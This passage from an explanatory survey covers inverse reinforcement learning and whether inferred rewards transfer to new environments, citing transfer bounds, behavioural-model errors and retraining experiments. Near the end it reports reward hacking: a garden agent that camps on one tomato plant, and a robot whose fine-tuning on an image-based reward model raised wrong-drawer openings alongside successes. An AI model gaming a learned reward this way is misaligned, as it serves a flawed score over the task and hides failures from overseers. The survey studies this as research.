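When the angle is small, halving it quadruples the bound. The factor C depends on the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the size of the rewards and the randomness of the demonstrators.

For two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, σ = 1, rewards between −1 and 1 and an equal chance of starting in either state, the formula gives a C of about 10¹⁸. To guarantee a transfer loss below 1, the inferred reward would have to explain both demonstrators with an error below 10⁻¹⁸. Much of C's size comes from a factor of exp(20), which appears because a soft-optimal demonstrator may take some actions extremely rarely. With a different entropy bonus that makes bad actions less rare, C falls to about 10¹².

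Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that these are worst-case guarantees and that it may be possible to improve the constants. The theorem is more useful for comparing pairs of source environments than for predicting how much data a learner needs.

They tested the comparison on a 6-by-6 grid with wind. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength, where strength is the probability that the wind pushes the agent an extra square. The strength ranged from 1% to 100%, and each demonstrator provided between 1,000 and a million recorded runs. The learner then had to use the inferred reward in two new environments. The first had a full-strength south wind. The second, which resembles swapping the doors, had no wind but gave each action the effect of a different one, so that "right" moved the agent down, for example.

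Stronger winds made the second principal angle larger. As the theorem predicts, the inferred rewards were then closer to the true ones and transferred better to both new environments, especially the one with rearranged actions. However, learning these rewards took a large number of demonstrations, even on this small grid. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to the learner overfitting to accidental features of the recorded behaviour, and suggest restricting the reward to fewer unknowns.

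### Small changes from a single environment

A reward inferred from one demonstrator can also transfer if the target environment is similar enough to the source. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's behaviour, the transfer loss is at most proportional to

D² sin²(θ_max)

Here θ_max is the *largest* principal angle between the source and target environments, and D is the greatest distance between any two of the learner's candidate rewards. The angle shrinks to zero as the two environments' transition probabilities become the same.

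This result and the impossibility theorems by Skalse and colleagues and by Skalse and Abate are both correct, although they seem to conflict. Under those theorems, rewards that fit the same behaviour can disagree completely after even a small change in dynamics. This result makes different assumptions about the rewards and measures errors differently.

The impossibility theorems apply to rewards that can depend on the next state, as in the example of the worn wheel. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restrict rewards to functions of the state and the action, which leaves potential shaping as the only ambiguity.

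They also limit the size of the rewards, because shaping with large enough numbers could still cause a failure after a tiny change. Suppose the doors in the original building become unreliable and lead to the wrong room with probability p. Every reward with d + 9Δ = 9 fits the old behaviour. In the new building, the learner calculates the advantage of door a as

d + 9(1 − 2p)Δ = 9 − 18pΔ

With p = 0.01, the learner chooses the wrong door if Δ is above 50. For example, if it inferred that room X gives 60 more reward per step than room Y, and that using door a gives 531 less reward than using door b, its transfer loss would be 8.82, close to the maximum. But if every reward must lie between −1 and 1, d is at least −2 and Δ is at most 11/9. The learner then chooses correctly unless the doors lead to the wrong room more than 41% of the time.

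The two results also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the size of rewards, so a slight preference for one room is as far as possible from a slight preference for the other. Confusing them causes little transfer loss, because both preferences are slight. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound this loss but don't require it to be zero. An earlier paper of theirs, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), shows that lossless transfer to new dynamics requires recovering the reward up to a constant, which one demonstrator can't ensure unless the learner restricts the form of the reward.

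The guarantee is therefore consistent with the impossibility theorems, but it covers only very small changes. In a two-state environment with the same settings as before, the formula ensures a transfer loss below 1 only when the largest principal angle is less than a tenth of a degree. A reward can still transfer under much larger changes, as in the example of the unreliable doors.

### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

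If several environments are available, the learner should request demonstrations in the ones that reveal the most about the reward. Villin and colleagues developed a method for this, intended for settings where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the weight of an object or the friction of a surface, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

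The learner starts with a fixed list of possible dynamics and works in two phases:

1. In the warm-up, it requests demonstrations under each set of dynamics in turn, until its estimate of the reward is roughly right.
2. In the active phase, it calculates which dynamics would reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least well. It requests a demonstration there, updates its estimate and repeats.

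The calculation in the second phase relies on how sensitive the demonstrator's behaviour is to the reward. A demonstration under particular dynamics is informative about one part of the reward if a small change in that part would noticeably change what the demonstrator does. If the change wouldn't affect behaviour at all, no number of demonstrations under those dynamics can help determine that part.

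The same sensitivity determines the transfer loss, because an error in the reward is harmful only if it changes what the learner does. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the loss under each set of dynamics is at most the remaining information gain under those dynamics times a factor that doesn't depend on the dynamics. The environment with the most remaining information gain therefore has the largest bound on the loss, and requesting a demonstration there lowers that bound.

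Ignoring logarithmic factors, the upper bound on the worst transfer loss over the listed dynamics shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Ten times as many demonstrations therefore reduce the bound to about a tenth. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the same increase would reduce it to about a third. The new rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are listed, although a longer list can require a longer warm-up.

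For dynamics not on the list, the bound has an extra term that more demonstrations can't reduce. It covers any part of the reward that matters in the new environment but isn't revealed by any of the listed environments. For instance, if the list contained only the original and swapped doors, the reward in S would remain unknown however often the demonstrator walked through them.

### How many demonstrations the choice saves

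In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave the learner ten randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions each. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst transfer loss over 1,000 new environments. In one version, the ten source environments were about equally different from one another, and in the other, some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Equally different sources | Unevenly different sources |
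|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Cloning from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

The numbers are average losses multiplied by 100. When the sources were equally different, almost all of the benefit came from using several environments, and taking them in turn worked nearly as well as choosing among them. Choosing helped much more when some of the sources were nearly redundant.

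The last two rows bear on the argument for rewards. When the demonstrations came from a single environment, the inferred reward did worse in new environments than a copy of the demonstrator's policy. Inferring a reward helped only when the learner had seen the demonstrator under several sets of dynamics. These are worst-case results in random environments, so they don't show that copying the policy is generally better when demonstrations come from only one environment.

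Another experiment used 100 mazes, each with 49 positions and three goals of different value. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the transfer loss that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. The paper bases its claim that the method needs "up to five times fewer" demonstrations on this result. But the theorems require the warm-up, and the version that includes it spent the first third of its demonstrations taking the mazes in turn and caught up only after about 60. Villin and colleagues conclude that their warm-up is longer than necessary.

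The learner often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. These mazes were informative because a soft-optimal demonstrator with no reachable goal wanders at random. From one such demonstration, the learner could infer that all the ordinary squares the demonstrator could reach were equally valuable.

The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows, so that only the weights are missing. They also assume that the learner knows how random the demonstrator's choices are, which in the notation used here means knowing σ. If the learner has the wrong value of σ, the bounds gain an error that grows with how far the demonstrator is from the assumed behaviour. The experiments meet both conditions because the researchers generated the demonstrations from a soft-optimal policy and listed every state and action as a feature.

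The method also has to compute a new policy for each set of dynamics whenever it updates the reward, which takes a lot of computation when there are many sets. Villin and colleagues tested it only in environments small enough to solve exactly. They suggest that a neural network could learn the features in larger ones.

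## What must be assumed about the demonstrator

Villin and colleagues' learner has to know how random the demonstrator's choices are, and every other method of inferring rewards needs a similar assumption. A behavioural model, the assumed link between a reward and the behaviour it produces, lets an observer separate what a demonstrator wants from the demonstrator's mistakes. This gives inferred rewards an advantage over copying. A clone of someone who takes the wrong door 5% of the time will do so just as often, but a learner with the right reward can always take the correct door. If the behavioural model is wrong, however, the observer will mistake the demonstrator's errors for goals.

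### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who has no behavioural model and has to infer one together with the reward. They call the demonstrator's way of turning a reward into a policy a planner. A planner might maximize reward perfectly, forget things, or look only one step ahead. They assume the observer knows the environment and the demonstrator's policy exactly, so any difficulty in inferring the reward and planner can't come from a shortage of data.

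Suppose the demonstrator in the two-room building always takes door a to room X. At least four explanations fit, and they lead a learner to behave differently after someone swaps the doors:

| Demonstrator's reward | Demonstrator's planner | Learner's door after the swap | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step in X | picks the best action | b | 0 |
| −1 per step in X | picks the worst action | a | 9 |
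| 0 everywhere | takes door a whatever the reward | either | 0 or 9 |
| 1 for each action the policy takes | picks the highest immediate reward | a | 9 |

In the second explanation, the demonstrator hates room X and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. Reversing both the reward and the planner always leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward is compatible with every policy, since a planner could ignore the reward and produce that policy. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they also show that whatever the learner does, some compatible reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. If rewards depend only on the state and lie between −1 and 1, the largest loss in the two-room building is 18. The learner's safest choice is to toss a coin. When one room is worth 1 and the other −1, this loses 9 on average, whichever room is the good one.

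Demonstrations in several environments can resolve the ambiguity that remains under a correct model, but they don't resolve this one. When someone swaps the doors, a person who wants to be in X switches to door b, and so does a person who hates X and always does the worst thing. As before, let d be the reward for using door a minus the reward for using door b, and Δ the reward per step in X minus the reward per step in Y. An observer who assumes that the demonstrator tries to do badly reads the same door frequencies as

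d + 9Δ = −9

d − 9Δ = 9

so d = 0 and Δ = −1. Two buildings identify the opposite of the true reward just as precisely as they identified the true one. They do rule out a maximizer with a fixed reward for taking door a, who would have kept using that door after the swap.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

The usual way to choose among explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces them. As in the maze, the complexity of the pair can't be much less than that of the policy. The explanations with a zero reward and a copying reward need only the policy and a few extra instructions, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Turning the true explanation into its opposite takes only two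 minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's reward from its negative.

The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. In a contrived language, the true explanation could be a single character. Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time doesn't change the result, limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's favours the copying reward.

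Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than these degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would reject the sensible account. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for products. A full account of human planning would have to specify the size of that effect for each person and product. The conjecture is plausible for people but need not hold for simpler demonstrators, since "maximizes time in room X" is about as short as "always takes door a". The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture.

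People nevertheless infer each other's wishes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, that they did not get from observation alone. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging by the odds of the cards, or she may want Bob to win and be judging by his confidence that he will. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two rewards are exact opposites. Examining Alice's brain could settle the question, but only for someone who already knew which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob's behaviour.

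If we assume only that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the demonstrator who hates room X and always ends up there. We still can't tell which explanation of Alice's behavior is right, because she acts sensibly under either one.

### Which modelling errors are harmless

In practice, observers choose a behavioural model and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate work out exactly how a demonstrator can depart from each standard model without making the inferred reward wrong. They judge the inferred reward in the source environment by two criteria. The weaker requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank *all* policies in the same order.

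| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | wrong noise level only |
| Soft-optimal | no simple description | wrong noise level only |

The exactly optimal model assumes that every action is optimal, so no action can count as a mistake. If the demonstrator takes door b once in twenty-one tries, the observer would have to conclude that the demonstrator doesn't care which room they end up in, because an optimal agent would use both doors only if the rewards made them equally good.

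Assuming the wrong noise level is less harmful because it only rescales the inferred reward. Suppose the demonstrator has σ = 3 and takes door a twenty times as often as door b, but the observer assumes σ = 1. The observer then infers a reward of 1/3 per step in room X instead of 1, which still leads to the right door before and after a swap. The error matters if the learner has to weigh the reward against a known penalty. If the door to X carries a penalty of 5, the demonstrator would still take it, since X is worth 9, but the learner values X at only 3 and stays away, for a transfer loss of 4.

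Skalse and Abate show that any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward must be somewhat sensitive to the reward's scale. As a reward shrinks toward zero, behaviour must get closer to what it would be with no reward. If scale made no difference, people would therefore behave as if they had no reward, whatever they wanted.

The weaker standard allows errors that can ruin transfer. Suppose a building has three doors. Door a leads to room X, worth 1 per step, door b to room Z, worth 0.5 per step, and door c to room Y, worth nothing. Door c is next to door a, so the demonstrator takes door a 90% of the time, door c by accident 7% of the time, and door b only 3%. An observer with the Boltzmann-rational model correctly infers that door a is best but wrongly ranks door c above door b. This does no harm until someone locks door a. The learner then takes door c and earns nothing, when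 it could have earned 4.5 in room Z.

Even the two standard models of noisy behaviour are not interchangeable. Skalse and Abate point out that a soft-optimal demonstrator can choose a worse action more often than a better one, because it also values having future choices. Suppose one of the two actions in room X carries a penalty of 100, while neither action in room Y has a penalty. With σ = 3, a soft-optimal demonstrator gets an entropy bonus of about 2.1 per step in Y by varying its actions, which exceeds the reward of 1 in X. It goes to Y about 25 times as often as to X, and an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality wrongly concludes that Y is the better room.

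### When the demonstrator is wrong about the world

All three standard models assume that the demonstrator and the observer agree about the dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two disagree, however slightly, the observer can't be sure of recovering even the right optimal policies, whatever the target environment. On their scale, where a reward and its exact opposite are 1 apart, no method can guarantee that the error in the inferred reward is below 0.5. This is because some pairs of nearly opposite rewards lead to the same behaviour under the demonstrator's beliefs, so any reward the observer infers must be far from at least one of them.

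Suppose someone has swapped the doors, but the demonstrator has an old floor plan and keeps taking door a in the hope of reaching room X. The observer knows that door a now leads to Y. If rewards can depend only on the state, the observer calculates

9(r_Y − r_X) = 9

and concludes that room Y is worth 1 more per step than room X. The restriction to state-only rewards, which ensured a unique answer when the demonstrator knew the building, now ensures a unique wrong one. A learner with this reward will look for Y in every building it enters.

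The comparison with cloning counts against the argument that rewards transfer. If someone puts the doors back, a clone of this demonstrator takes door a and earns 9, while the learner with the inferred reward goes to Y and earns 0. The learner does worse because it has interpreted the demonstrator's mistake about one door as a preference, which it applies everywhere, whereas the clone has copied only the mistake.

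Learning from several environments doesn't remove the problem if the demonstrator fails to notice that they differ. A demonstrator who uses the old floor plan in both buildings prefers door a by 9 each time:

d + 9Δ = 9

d − 9Δ = 9

The solution is d = 9 and Δ = 0. The observer concludes that the demonstrator enjoys using door a and has no preference between the rooms. The method that had separated the goal from the door now produces a reward function that favors copying the old policy. If the observer knew about the floor plan, it could recover the true reward by using the dynamics the demonstrator believes in. A related error is to misjudge which options the demonstrator had, for example by not knowing that a door was locked. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that errors of this kind can be catastrophic.

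Skalse and Abate prove similar results for the discount factor. Suppose a walker can stop at a café for an immediate reward of 5 or continue to a restaurant for a reward of 8 two steps later. The walker is impatient, with γ = 0.5, so the restaurant is worth only 0.25 × 8 = 2 to them now, and the café is better by 3. An observer who knows the café's value and assumes γ = 0.9 solves

5 − 0.81w = 3

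and estimates the restaurant's reward w at about 2.5. In a town where both places are next door, a learner with this estimate picks the café and loses 3.

This sensitivity is worrying because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, as Skalse and Abate note. Psychologists have also found that people discount hyperbolically, which no single discount factor reproduces.

### Modelling and learning biases

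One response is to build better behavioural models. Researchers have developed versions of inverse reinforcement learning for demonstrators who discount hyperbolically or dislike risk. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested many models from psychology in *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference*. According to Skalse and Abate, the tests showed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves.

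Chan and colleagues also found that irrational behaviour can reveal more than optimal behaviour if the observer models it correctly. Suppose the restaurant in the walker example is worth either 7 or 30. A patient walker with γ = 0.9 goes there in both cases, so the observer can't tell which value is correct. A walker with γ = 0.5 goes there only if it is worth 30, so an observer who knows the walker is impatient can infer the value from a single choice. If the possible values were 4 and 8, the patient walker's choice would be more informative.

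In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather Than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the demonstrator's biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of this work "a promising first try" and describe two ways to make such learning possible. The learner can start from a model of noisy rationality and adjust it to fit the behaviour, or it can train on examples where the reward is known.

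Known rewards would help with the outdated floor plan. An observer could pay the demonstrator to go to room Y and watch them take door b, which now leads to X. The observer would learn that the demonstrator confuses the doors, and could correct for this when inferring what they want in unpaid tasks. The correction assumes that the demonstrator wants the money and makes the same mistake whether or not they are paid. Starting near noisy rationality likewise assumes that people are roughly rational. Both approaches add a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties.

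### Error bounds for imperfect demonstrators

Another response is to accept some error and limit the damage. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends its guarantee for two or more environments to imperfect demonstrators. Let ε_mis be the largest difference between the return of the demonstrator's actual behaviour and that of soft-optimal behaviour, taken over every reward the learner considers. With K demonstrators, the error in fitting their behaviour grows from ε̂ to

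ε̂ + 2K ε_mis

More demonstrations can't reduce the second term. The bound on transfer loss multiplies the whole sum by the factor that was about 10¹⁸ in a two-state example, so it gives no useful guarantee for a human demonstrator.

Villin and colleagues obtain a much smaller multiplier. They define ε_mis as the most that the demonstrator loses, by the true reward, in any of the listed environments. This adds a term proportional to ε_mis to their bound on transfer loss, and the constants in their proof make it at most about 16 times ε_mis. They summarize that the learned reward "transfers as well as the expert itself", apart from the error due to limited data.

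The smaller multiplier requires the stronger assumption that a single reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every listed environment. This allows for a person who is slightly wrong about the objective, or whose noise level differs slightly from the assumed one. But in a ten-step task with σ = 1 and feature vectors of length 1, the two sets of reward weights can be only 1/110 apart at most, ignoring differences that no listed environment could reveal. If the true weights have length 1, the assumed noise level can then be wrong by only about 1%. The demonstrator with the old floor plan is far outside this range, because the reward that explains their behaviour in both buildings is one for using door a.

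These bounds can hold alongside Skalse and Abate's negative theorems because a small error in belief can cause a large loss. Suppose a demonstrator gets −1,000 if a wheel lands on X and 1,001 if it lands on Y. They believe the wheel is fair, so they expect to gain 0.5 per spin. If the wheel actually lands on X 55% of the time, they lose about 100 per spin on average. Because the demonstrator's suboptimality is large, the bounds allow a correspondingly large transfer loss. Like the guarantee for a single environment, both bounds also exclude many of the extreme rewards behind the negative theorems.

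Skalse and Abate also prove that under any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, a tiny change in the observed policy can make the inferred reward almost the opposite of the true one. Their proof relies on nearly indifferent demonstrators, whose behaviour would barely change if their reward were reversed. They acknowledge that rewards producing such indifference are unlikely and suggest excluding them.

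Both bounds need further conditions because a small loss for the demonstrator does not guarantee transfer. Suppose the demonstrator in the three-door building chooses soft-optimally with σ = 3, but never uses door b, wrongly believing it leads to a pit. Avoiding b raises their average return from about 7.9 to 8.6, because they take the best door more often. With the entropy bonus included, they lose only about 0.6. But an observer who doesn't know about the imagined pit infers that room Z is terrible. When someone locks door a, the learner chooses the worthless room Y over Z and loses 4.5.

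## Using the reward in the new environment

Even a learner with the right reward has to find out which door leads to room X in the swapped building. If it tries door a first, it is stuck in room Y for the rest of the run and loses 9, as much as the clone does. The learner makes this mistake only once, but in a larger environment it may have to make many mistakes. Ng and Russell's sentence compares descriptions of a task and leaves out what it takes to turn a description into behaviour.

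### What a new policy costs

Finding a good policy for the reward in the new environment is easy when the dynamics are known and there are few states, because a computer can calculate the optimal policy directly. An accurate simulator also makes it easy, since the learner can fail millions of times without breaking anything.

Learning by trial and error in the real environment is much more expensive. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, report that the best exploration methods need about

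H³SA/ε²

practice runs to come within ε of the optimal return, where H is the number of steps in a run, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With 20 steps, 100 states, four actions and ε = 1, it gives 3.2 million runs. A robot that completed one run per minute would need about six years.

*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) points out that when a physical robot starts out bad at a step of a task, most of its attempts fail, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. Operators can save time by restarting the robot just before the difficult step, but it may then learn to handle only the arrangement of objects it restarts from.

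### Training a new agent on a learned reward

Retraining can also expose errors in a learned reward, even if the environment stays the same. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this with rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour. One agent, the sampler, supplied the clips and trained on the reward while it was still being learned. The researchers then froze the reward and trained a second agent, the relearner, on it from scratch. They scored both agents by the true reward.

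On the simulated half-cheetah, the algorithm learned each reward from 2,000 comparisons while the sampler practised for between 1 million and 8 million steps. For each amount of practice, McKinney and colleagues learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. More practice made the samplers better but the relearners worse, probably because a skilled sampler produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons contain little information about the clumsy behaviour a new agent starts with.

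A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a good room and a bad room, connected by a narrow gap. The samplers mostly stayed in the good room, so the data hardly constrained the learned rewards in the bad one. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging made little difference to the samplers, so evaluating only the samplers would have missed the improvement. In a smaller, simpler room, training the sampler for longer did not noticeably harm the relearners.

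Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, found the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning. They inferred state-only rewards from 100 demonstrations with a standard adversarial method and trained new agents on them in the source environment. The simulated ant ended up with a negative score, and three other robots stopped improving well short of the demonstrator's level. Older algorithms compute a complete policy for every guess at the reward, but newer ones save time by changing the reward and the policy together in small steps, so the final reward may not be able to train an agent from scratch.

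Sapora and colleagues made three main changes. They kept the behaviour of all earlier policies as training data for the reward, averaged several reward models, and occasionally restarted the policy during training. New agents then did much better. The improved rewards also beat behavioural cloning when the experimenters changed the lengths of the robots' limbs.

To speed up retraining, Sapora and colleagues also searched for a good shaping term over 300 rounds of 64 candidates each, a total of 19,200 shortened training runs. They acknowledge that on a real robot this search would probably take more time than it saved.

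Some frozen rewards still work. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), new agents usually did slightly worse than the original ones on a simulated walker, but sometimes did better on a four-legged robot. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) reused rewards computed from camera images after changing the objects, their positions or the camera's viewpoint. Its own reward model still led to high success rates, while competing models failed badly.

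*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent in a small garden that gets a reward the first time it visits each tomato plant. In many of the comparisons between runs, the run that visited more plants won, so the algorithm learned to reward *every* step onto a square with a tomato. An agent trained on this learned reward goes to one plant and stays there.

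### Inferring the reward with the target in view

The usual procedure is to infer a reward in the source environment and then plan with it in the target. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares this modular method with a coupled one that solves both problems together. The learner has recordings of a soft-optimal demonstrator in the source environment and recordings, without rewards, of how the target environment responds to actions.

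Both methods use the same two equations. Solving the Bellman equation for the source environment gives the reward, once the researchers fix the reward of one action in each state. Solving the soft Bellman equation for the target environment turns that reward into Q-values and a policy. The modular method solves the source equation as well as it can, then solves the target equation as if the resulting reward were correct. The coupled method keeps adjusting its source solution while it solves the target equation.

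A simplified source equation with one unknown shows the difference:

q = 1 + 0.9q

The solution is 10, but suppose the computer stops at 9.5. The modular method passes the whole error of 0.5 on to the target problem, and would pass on twice as much if the error were twice as large, so the error has a first-order effect. The equation can be used to correct this error. At 9.5, the right side exceeds the left by 0.05, and dividing by 1 − 0.9 gives the missing 0.5. Hao and colleagues prove that solving the two equations together builds a similar correction into the target equation, which removes the first-order effect.

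The coupled method doesn't remove every source error. If the learner has too few recordings to estimate the source dynamics well, the source equation is wrong and both methods become less accurate. If the modular method solved its source equation exactly, it would have no leftover error to pass on. As the amount of data grows, Hao and colleagues' guarantees for the two methods improve at the same rate.

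The guarantees require the target recordings to include the states and actions that the best target policy would use. For the coupled method, the *source* recordings must include them too. In the swapped building, for example, the best policy takes door b, so the demonstrator must sometimes have taken door b in the original building. The demonstrator also has to use the action with the fixed reward often enough. The modular method's guarantee requires the source recordings to cover everything in the target recordings, and it places a further condition on the target data.

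Hao and colleagues tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. The target environment had slightly different dynamics and a higher discount factor. The learner had 25,000 target runs of 20 steps each, but as few as 2,500 source runs. The table gives results for the smallest source dataset with σ = 0.05 in the target, averaged over 100 experiments. The errors are mean squared errors, and the transfer loss includes the entropy bonus.

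| Method | Error in target state values | Error in inferred reward | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 83.38 | 5.63 | 0.171 |
| Coupled | 6.74 | 4.76 | 0.168 |
| Coupled, starting from the modular solution | 6.42 | 18.62 | 0.168 |

The coupled method reduced the error in state values by more than 90% but the transfer loss by only about 2%. Most of the modular method's error was in how highly it valued the actions it chose, and correcting those values barely changed its choices. The coupled method is therefore much better at predicting how well patients will do under a policy, but only slightly better at choosing treatments. The same pattern held when the dynamics changed about six times as much.

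The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the idea that the reward is what transfers. The version in that row inferred a reward with more than three times the modular method's error, yet its policy was slightly better. In another test, Hao and colleagues removed a penalty that kept the source solution stable. The inferred reward became much less accurate, but the target policy remained competitive. A reward from the coupled method can therefore work well enough in the target environment that helped shape it even if it describes the task inaccurately, but the same errors might matter in a third environment.

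Consulting the target environment may take little extra work, because the learner needs information about its dynamics to plan there anyway. But the learner may then have to infer the reward again for each new target, whereas the original argument treats the reward as a finished description that anyone can reuse.

Other methods produce a reward without access to the target environment. Villin and colleagues do so by choosing informative source environments. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* averages a bounded set of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. A policy's return under the average reward equals the average of its returns under the individual rewards, so planning with the average reward gives the policy that does best on average across the set. The result depends on how the learner weights the rewards. The paper shows that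 treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, a common choice, favours some policies over others before the learner has observed any behaviour.

### Starting from the old policy

The old policy can reduce the amount of training needed to learn a new one. Suppose a robot has to set 20 switches in order, each to one of two positions. A single mistake ends the attempt, and the robot gets a reward only after setting all 20 correctly. A robot that acts at random needs about a million attempts on average to get its first reward.

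*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) lets an existing policy guide the robot for the first part of each attempt before the new policy takes over. Once the new policy succeeds from that point, it takes over earlier, until it no longer needs the guide. If the guide gets through all 20 switches half the time, the robot first practises only the last switch, then the last two, and so on. Each stage takes at most about four attempts on average, so the robot needs at most about 80 on average in total.

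One test of the method used a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up objects from camera images and received a reward for each success. With 20 demonstrations, a cloned policy succeeded 19% of the time. Reinforcement learning never succeeded when it had the demonstrations as data but no guide. With the cloned policy as a guide, the new policy succeeded 91% of the time. With 200 demonstrations, reinforcement learning reached 92% with or without the guide, and with 20,000 the cloned policy alone reached 92%. Combining the two was therefore most useful when demonstrations were scarce.

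Xie and colleagues show when an old policy can't help. Let C be the largest factor by which an optimal policy uses any state and action more often than the old policy does. They prove that, in the worst case, any method needs at least about

H³S min(C, A)/ε²

runs. If C is larger than the number of actions, the old policy doesn't improve on this worst case. In the swapped building, the optimal policy always takes door b, while a clone of the original demonstrator takes it about once in 21 tries. C is therefore 21 and there are only two actions, so the learner might as well start from scratch.

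Even a very good old policy reduces this bound by at most a factor of A, which in the earlier example would lower it from 3.2 million runs to 800,000. The saving in the switch example is far larger because the comparison there is with random exploration. Methods that keep track of what they haven't tried also avoid the million attempts, but Uchendu and colleagues note that these methods are hard to use with neural networks that learn from images.

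An old policy can also make learning safer when mistakes are dangerous. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a guide in a controlled environment, such as a laboratory, where unsafe actions are acceptable. The guide learns to explore safely before anyone specifies the task. In the target environment, where unsafe actions are not acceptable, it helps choose actions while the new policy is unreliable, and its influence then fades. In their experiments, this made transfer safe and learning faster. However, the guide's knowledge of what is safe must still be correct in the target environment. If room Y were dangerous and the doors were swapped, a guide trained in the original building would lead the learner into it.

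A policy and a reward together can do better than either alone when the policy still reaches useful states but makes mistakes there, and the reward is accurate enough to correct them. *DrS* (2024) reports such a case. Its algorithm produces a policy as a by-product of learning a reward. Training that policy further on new tasks worked best with the learned reward, which did slightly better than a reward that engineers wrote by hand. With a reward given only at certain stages of the task, results varied widely despite the good starting policy.

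But a good starting policy doesn't protect against a flawed reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with a robot policy trained on demonstrations and trained it further with a reward model that judges camera images. The robot's task was to open the middle drawer. Its success rate, initially 17.2%, rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer, initially 14.1%, rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success instead raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

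The reward model gave opening the wrong drawer a much higher score than most other failures. If training penalizes moving away from the starting policy, as in RLHF, it scales the probability of each outcome in proportion to exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the robot starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures, with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the new proportions are 30%, 25% and 45%. Successes and wrong drawers both become more common, so a researcher who watched only the success rate would think training had gone well.

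Luo and colleagues suggest scoring the starting policy's attempts before training to see which failures score above average. They also repaired the reward by editing the images so that objects the instruction didn't mention appeared in their original positions. On a physical robot, policies trained with the original reward opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.8% for those trained with the repaired reward and 8.3% for the starting policy. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead keep updating the reward as the policy changes. They argue that rewards learned from expert demonstrations are unreliable on failed attempts, which are common while a policy is still learning.
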